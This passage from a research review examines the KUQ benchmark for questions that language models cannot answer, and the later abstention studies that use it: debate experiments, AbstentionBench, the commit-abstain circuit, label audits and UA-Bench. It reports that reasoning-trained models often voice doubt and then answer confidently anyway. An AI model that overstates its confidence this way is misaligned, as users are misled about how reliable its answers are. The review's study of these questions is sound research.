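Even before fine-tuning, 13B-Chat failed to give the right answer to about two thirds of the "known" questions. An honest "I don't know" to any of these would count as a false alarm under the scoring. SelfAware has the same problem. Yin and colleagues argue that models plausibly know the answers because Wikipedia contains them, but in their tests GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of the answerable questions correctly, and text-davinci-001 only 10.61%.

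### Does expressed uncertainty improve a debate?

The 2024 paper's last experiment tested whether the fine-tuned models are more useful in a multi-agent debate, where several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Amayuelas and colleagues used three agents and two rounds on four benchmarks. The fine-tuned models did better, which the abstract attributes to their improved ability to express uncertainty.

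The idea is reasonable because debating agents tend to agree in the end. Du, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* that the agents almost always converge on a single answer. A wrong agent that sounds certain may persuade the others, and admitting doubt would give them a reason to discount what it says.

The experiment does not isolate expressed uncertainty as the cause. Fine-tuning changes the answers themselves as well as their tone, as the fall in accuracy on known questions shows. It may also change how long the answers are and how readily an agent changes its answer when others disagree. Separating these effects would have required a control, such as a debate between the same fine-tuned models with every expression of doubt removed from the messages. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence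 Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) included a control of this type. Its agents normally gave a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the control prompt left out every mention of confidence.

Another possible cause is the vote that usually ends a debate. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five agents with a simple majority vote on their first answers. Averaged over seven benchmarks, a single Qwen2.5-7B agent was right 72.1% of the time, the best form of debate reached 73.8%, and voting without debate reached 76.9%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

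Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model of belief. Each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer. Let $\alpha_1$ be its tally for the right answer and $\alpha_0$ its total, so that its belief in the right answer is $p=\alpha_1/\alpha_0$. The agent then sees $N$ answers, including its own, and adds one to the tally for each. If all the agents began with the same belief, about $Np$ of those answers will be right, and the expected new belief is

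$$\frac{\alpha_1+Np}{\alpha_0+N}=\frac{p\,\alpha_0+Np}{\alpha_0+N}=p.$$

Individual debates can move the belief towards the truth or away from it, but on average the discussion leaves it unchanged.

Confidence can change this if the agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more often right. Suppose two agents give the right answer with a confidence of 8 and two give the same wrong answer with a confidence of 5. Counting the votes equally produces a tie, but weighting them by confidence puts the right answer ahead by 16 to 10. If the wrong agents are more confident, the same rule makes the debate worse.

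*DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024), which shares two authors with KUQ, tested this more directly. It kept the model fixed and changed only what the agents learned about one another's confidence. The researchers estimated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, and stated it in the prompt as a number from 1 to 10. With Mistral-7B, average accuracy was 0.53 in a standard debate and 0.53 or 0.54 with the confidence scores, depending on how the researchers calculated them. With Llama-3-8B, it was 0.63 with or without the scores.

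Poor estimates were part of the problem. The two methods gave a correct answer a higher confidence than an incorrect one only about 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yoffe and colleagues also tested a perfect signal, using the answer key to assign 10 to every correct agent and 1 to every incorrect one. Stating these scores in the prompt raised accuracy to 0.57 for Mistral and 0.67 for Llama, a gain of only 4 percentage points even though the scores identified the correct agents. With the same scores, accuracy reached 0.67 and 0.72 when the researchers changed the model's attention weights directly so that it focused more on the confident agents.

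These results make it less likely that hedging alone caused the gain in the KUQ experiment, though they don't rule it out. Words such as "I'm not sure" might influence an agent more than a number does, and a model that has learned to express doubt might also respond to it better.

Another difficulty is that fine-tuning on KUQ teaches a model to distinguish questions that have answers from questions that don't, while a debate requires doubt about a particular answer. The benchmarks used for debates consist of questions with right answers, and all three agents face the same question. Doubt about whether it has an answer would apply to all of them equally, so it gives no reason to trust one agent over another. Fine-tuning on KUQ might also improve a model's doubt about particular answers, but only as a side effect.

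Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained agents for the second kind of doubt. They rewarded agents for giving the right answer and for stating high confidence only when they were right. As a control, they trained other agents to choose the best answer from the group, with no reward for confidence. When both kinds of debate began with a deliberately varied set of answers, the agents with confidence training were more accurate in 15 of 16 comparisons across two models, by 0.1 to 5.2 percentage points. Some of these comparisons used parts of the same benchmark. This is better evidence that expressed confidence can help a debate, but the agents learned to state confidence from whether their own answers were right, which KUQ's labels do not record.

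## Use and criticism in abstention research, 2024 to 2026

Later researchers used KUQ's categories, its questions or both. Some found that a question with no definite answer can still merit a substantive reply, a problem the original tests had hidden.

### Explaining why a question has no answer

A bare "I don't know" leaves the user to guess what is wrong with the question. In *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained models to explain the problem. One of their examples is "What animal can be found at the top of the men's Wimbledon trophy?" A good reply points out that the ornament is a fruit.

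They drew on KUQ's question classes and used its self-ask prompt as a baseline, but did not train or test on KUQ itself. One of their two test sets is a separate dataset with a similar name, KUQP.

Their method starts with 20 handwritten pairs, each with an unanswerable question and an answerable counterpart. The counterpart of the Wimbledon question asks which fruit is on the trophy. Using these pairs as examples, a model rewrites thousands of ordinary questions into unanswerable ones. It then writes a reply to each, using a prompt that states the question's type of flaw. The same model scores how much each new question and reply differ from the original question and answer. The researchers discard those that differ too little and fine-tune the model on the rest.

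Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B improved at detecting unknown questions in all four classes tested. Prompts alone, including self-ask, did not reliably beat a plain instruction. Pairing each original question with a rewritten one also makes a question's source a weaker clue to whether it has an answer than it is in KUQ, because the two questions share a topic and most of their words. The filter is less convincing, since a rewritten question can differ a lot from the original and still have an answer. Deng and colleagues consider this unlikely.

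*Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes aspect-based causal abstention, a prompting method that needs no training. A model answers the same question from several angles, such as history and literature, and the system compares the answers. If they conflict, it abstains and explains the conflict. If they mostly amount to "I don't know", it abstains and says that it lacks the knowledge. Otherwise it combines the answers. When asked who the bell ringer of Notre Dame is, several leading models named Quasimodo, a character in a novel, whereas the historical angle brings up real people. Abstaining because answers conflict suits KUQ's controversial and ambiguous questions, and abstaining for lack of knowledge suits its unsolved problems. The method could miss a false assumption if the model accepts it from every angle.

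### KUQ in AbstentionBench

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets and tested 20 models on them. They included KUQ but left out SelfAware because its questions are not labelled by type. They expected similar results on the two datasets.

They sorted the questions into scenarios and dropped KUQ's counterfactuals. They were unsure whether a model should abstain from such questions, because speculation or a creative answer may be the better response. That seems right, since someone who asks how long the First World War would have lasted without the United States probably wants an argument.

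The table shows how the six KUQ categories map to scenarios. The last column gives abstention recall for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct across all the datasets in each scenario, so KUQ accounts for only part of each figure.

| KUQ category | Scenario in AbstentionBench | Recall in the whole scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Future unknown | Answer unknown | 0.79 |
| Unsolved problem | Answer unknown | 0.79 |
| Controversial | Subjective | 0.73 |
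| False assumption | False premise | 0.53 |
| Ambiguous | Underspecified intent | 0.82 |
| Counterfactual | Dropped | – |

This model failed to flag nearly half of the false premises. Kirichenko and colleagues found that questions with unknown answers were the only scenario that did not cause the leading models difficulty. When they asked Qwen 2.5 32B the KUQ question "Which country will host 2050 Olympics?", it replied that nobody had chosen the host yet. The questions that best fit the name "known unknowns" are therefore among the easier ones for these models.

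AbstentionBench uses a language model, also Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to judge whether an answer is an abstention, instead of comparing answers with a list of phrases. The judge is given both the question and the answer. Under its instructions, abstention includes correcting a false premise, asking for clarification and presenting several points of view. This fixes a serious weakness of KUQ's own scoring, which could mark such replies as failures.

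The judge was 88% accurate on a test set of about 150 answers that the researchers labelled by hand. It missed 17% of the real abstentions, and 14% of the answers it flagged as abstentions were not. Its prompt includes the dataset's own label for whether the model should abstain, with a warning that the label may be wrong. If the label still influences the judge's output, the judge will tend to classify answers as abstentions when the label is "abstain", which would make models look better than they are.

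### Reasoning training

The best-known result from AbstentionBench is that training models to reason step by step lowered abstention by an average of 24%, measured in percentage points. Average recall fell from 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.46 for a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, and from 0.71 for Qwen 2.5 32B to 0.43 for s1.1, a reasoning model built on it. These are relative drops of 30% and 39%.

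The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards used in training favour confident answers.

However, the size of the effect varies a lot. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 0.66, close to GPT-4o's 0.69. The developers of the Tülu 3 models released a copy after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning lowered recall only from 0.53 to 0.51 in the model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.67 to 0.66 in the one with 70 billion. These figures are averages over the whole benchmark, which includes many maths and reading tasks, so the drop on KUQ could be smaller or larger.

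More recent evidence is also mixed. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on maths, with reinforcement learning as the last stage. When the prompt told the model to abstain where appropriate, this training lowered its recall on AbstentionBench from 59.5% to 49.9%. With an ordinary prompt, recall rose from 38.7% to 45.2%. The training made the model less responsive to an instruction to abstain but did not make it answer more often in general.

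### The commit-abstain margin

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, who developed aspect-based abstention, have also studied how a model comes to answer or abstain. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), they tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from KUQ and 1,000 from each of two other datasets.

Before a model writes a word, it gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a score called a logit. The researchers listed 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and the "I" of "I don't know". They counted all other tokens as the start of an answer. If $z_{c^*}$ is the highest logit among the answer tokens and $z_{a^*}$ the highest among the abstention tokens, the commit-abstain margin for a question $x$ is

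$$\Delta(x)=z_{c^*}(x)-z_{a^*}(x).$$

A margin of zero or more means that the model's most likely answer token is at least as likely as its most likely abstention token. On one unanswerable KUQ question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so its top answer token was $e^{3.25}\approx 26$ times as likely as its top abstention token.

On KUQ, the margin separated known from unknown questions with an average AUROC of 0.79, ranging from 0.68 for Qwen 3.5 9B to 0.91 for Gemma 3 12B. On average, the models preferred to answer 33% of the unknown questions and to abstain from 24% of the known ones.

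Some of that 33% may be good replies. "No one knows" begins with "No", and "Detroit never hosted the Olympics" begins with "Detroit", so both count as answers. The margin predicted the type of the full response 97.7% of the time on KUQ, but the researchers classified the full responses by searching for fixed patterns of abstention, which could miss the same replies.

They then looked for the parts of each model that determine the margin. The candidates were attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and MLP sublayers, which process each position separately. The search had three steps:

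1. Give each candidate a gate that can turn its output up or down, and adjust the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Continue from there twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate.
3. Call a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stays closed under pressure to open.

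The resulting circuit contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components. Components that promote commitment tended to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstention. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a model builds up a preference for answering and then corrects it too late and too weakly.

The term "abstention-promoting" is somewhat misleading. By the researchers' derivation, these components add more to the margin on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, so they push harder towards answering, or less hard towards abstaining, when the model should abstain. Strengthening them moderately made models answer fewer unanswerable questions but also abstain on more answerable ones. Removing them lowered AUROC by only 0.03 on average, compared with 0.17 for the commitment-promoting components. This looks more like general caution than an ability to detect unanswerable questions.

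### How much of the signal is style?

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict from the circuit's activity whether a question is answerable. The table compares the network's average accuracy with that of the margin alone.

| Dataset | Margin alone | Trained classifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 0.707 | 0.923 | 0.216 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.665 | 0.745 | 0.080 |
| MuSiQue | 0.704 | 0.774 | 0.070 |

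The gain on KUQ is by far the largest, and surface cues could explain much of the difference. KUQ's two classes come from different sources, whereas SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions were written to resemble its answerable ones. In MuSiQue, a question becomes unanswerable when the researchers remove a supporting document, so its wording reveals little about whether it can be answered. The paper does not include a classifier given only the question text, which would have been a useful comparison.

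It does include a different control, a network trained on the same number of randomly chosen components from outside the circuit. This network averaged only 0.716 on KUQ, so the signal is easier to read in some parts of the model than in others. But the search selected components that behave differently on the two classes of question, whatever the reason, so it would select a component that responds to the style of crowdsourced questions as readily as one that responds to missing knowledge.

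On SelfAware, which the classifier had not seen in training, average accuracy across 12 models rose from 0.67 with the margin alone to 0.76, still well below the 0.92 on KUQ. Treating every question as answerable would score 0.69 if the sample had SelfAware's usual mix of answerable and unanswerable questions.

One of the paper's case studies raises doubts about the labels. One KUQ question is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B replied, "Yes, data sharing and patient engagement can improve MS monitoring." KUQ labels the question unknown, so the reply counts as a failure and the classifier's abstention as a success. Many doctors would probably consider the reply reasonable, though short on detail.

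### An audit of the labels

Li and colleagues looked for such cases throughout AbstentionBench. They ran four of their own models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and flagged every item on which all four contradicted the label. They flagged 560 of KUQ's 3,247 items (17.2%), the fourth-highest rate among the 20 datasets. The highest rate was 32.6%, and the small BIG-Bench set of known unknowns had no flagged items.

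The researchers describe a flag as a strong reason to check an item by hand, not as proof that its label is wrong. The four models had similar training and may share faults. If every KUQ label were right, half of the items were unknown, and all four models wrongly answered the same 30% of those, the audit would still flag 15% of the items. The audit also misses any wrong label that at least one model agreed with. The true error rate could therefore be well below 17.2% or above it.

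Another result suggests that the share of wrong labels in KUQ is below 17.2%, or that classifiers learn the dataset's labelling errors. If 17.2% of the labels were wrong, a perfect judge of answerability would agree with only 82.8% of them. The classifier trained on the commit-abstain circuit agreed with 92.3% of the labels in its own sample of KUQ.

Li and colleagues found errors in both labels. Some "known" questions leave out so much that a model should ask for details, yet the dataset expects one narrow answer. This is a predictable result of taking questions from SQuAD without their passages. Some "unknown" questions invite analysis, such as one that asks how new technology for reaching extreme ocean depths will affect marine archaeology. All four models discussed the subject, and the benchmark counted this as a failure to abstain.

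The marine archaeology label is defensible in KUQ's terms, because nobody can know for certain how the field will develop. But AbstentionBench uses the label to mean that the model should abstain, when a good reply would describe likely effects, such as access to deeper wrecks, and say which are uncertain. Kirichenko and colleagues removed the counterfactual questions for much the same reason, but other categories also contain questions that call for informed speculation.

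The audit also includes "cleaned" scores, which Li and colleagues calculated after removing the two datasets with the highest rates, one on moral dilemmas and one on medicine. They kept KUQ, so these scores provide little evidence about it. F1 rose by 3 to 9 points for every training method they compared. Removing the items that models most often get "wrong" would raise scores even if every label were correct, so the rise does not confirm that the labels were bad. Li and colleagues also have a stake in the outcome, since they argue that label errors hide part of their own method's advantage.

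### Labels that go out of date

The labels on questions about the future can become outdated well before the date in the question. For example, the organisers will probably choose a host for the 2050 Olympics years in advance. If a crowd worker in 2023 asked who would win the 2024 US presidential election, that question now has an answer.

An outdated label penalises a model trained after the event for answering correctly and rewards one trained before it for abstaining. Newer models could therefore seem to get worse at abstaining just because their training data is more recent. Outdated labels could also account for some of the items in the audit, since four models that had all learned the answer in training would all contradict the label.

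AbstentionBench accounts for answers that change over time in another of its datasets, FreshQA, whose answers are regularly updated. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the October and December 2024 versions and expected models to abstain only on questions whose answers had changed between them. They describe no such check for KUQ. It would help to date each KUQ label and to review the questions about the future and unsolved problems before each new use.

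### One label for every model

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, make the more basic objection that labels in KUQ and similar datasets describe the question and are the same for every model, so they cannot explain why a particular model fails. The reason for the failure matters because it determines whether the model should ask the user or use a search engine.

The UA-Bench benchmark gives a model three options: answer the question, reply "Data Uncertain" if the question has no unique answer, or reply "Model Uncertain" if the question has an answer that the model cannot work out. The unanswerable knowledge questions come from SelfAware. "Model Uncertain" is the correct response to any answerable question that the model fails to answer correctly, so there is no fixed list of questions for it.

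Let $N$ be the number of unanswerable questions and $M$ the number of answerable ones that the model failed. If it replies "Data Uncertain" to $TP$ of the first group and $FP$ of the second, its precision and recall for that reply are

$$P=\frac{TP/N}{TP/N+FP/M},\qquad R=\frac{TP}{N}.$$

On the knowledge questions, GPT-5 mini had an F1 of 69.8%, Gemini 3 Flash 72.0%, Claude Sonnet 4 74.2% and the older GPT-4o 78.2%, the highest of all 18 models. These scores are only 3.1 to 11.5 points above the 66.7% that a model would get by always replying "Data Uncertain", which gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Switching on Qwen3's reasoning mode, or using the reasoning version of the model, lowered the score at four of five model sizes.

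Most models were worse at recognising the limits of their own knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 29.0% for "Model Uncertain", and Qwen3-8B without reasoning had 4.0%. This supports the objection, because a model can do fairly well on the kind of question in KUQ and still be poor at recognising those limits.

Fixed labels are well suited to questions that nobody can answer, because the correct label does not depend on the model. They also give every model the same test. In UA-Bench, by contrast, Gemini 3 Flash answered 32.3% of the answerable knowledge questions correctly and GPT-5 mini only 2.4%, so the benchmark measured their awareness of their own ignorance on different sets of questions. A difference in their scores may partly reflect the difference in questions.

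UA-Bench also depends on fixed labels for its unanswerable questions, and it puts them all in one group. Ren and colleagues suggest asking for clarification when the uncertainty comes from the question. That works for ambiguous questions but not for unsolved problems, which KUQ puts in separate categories.
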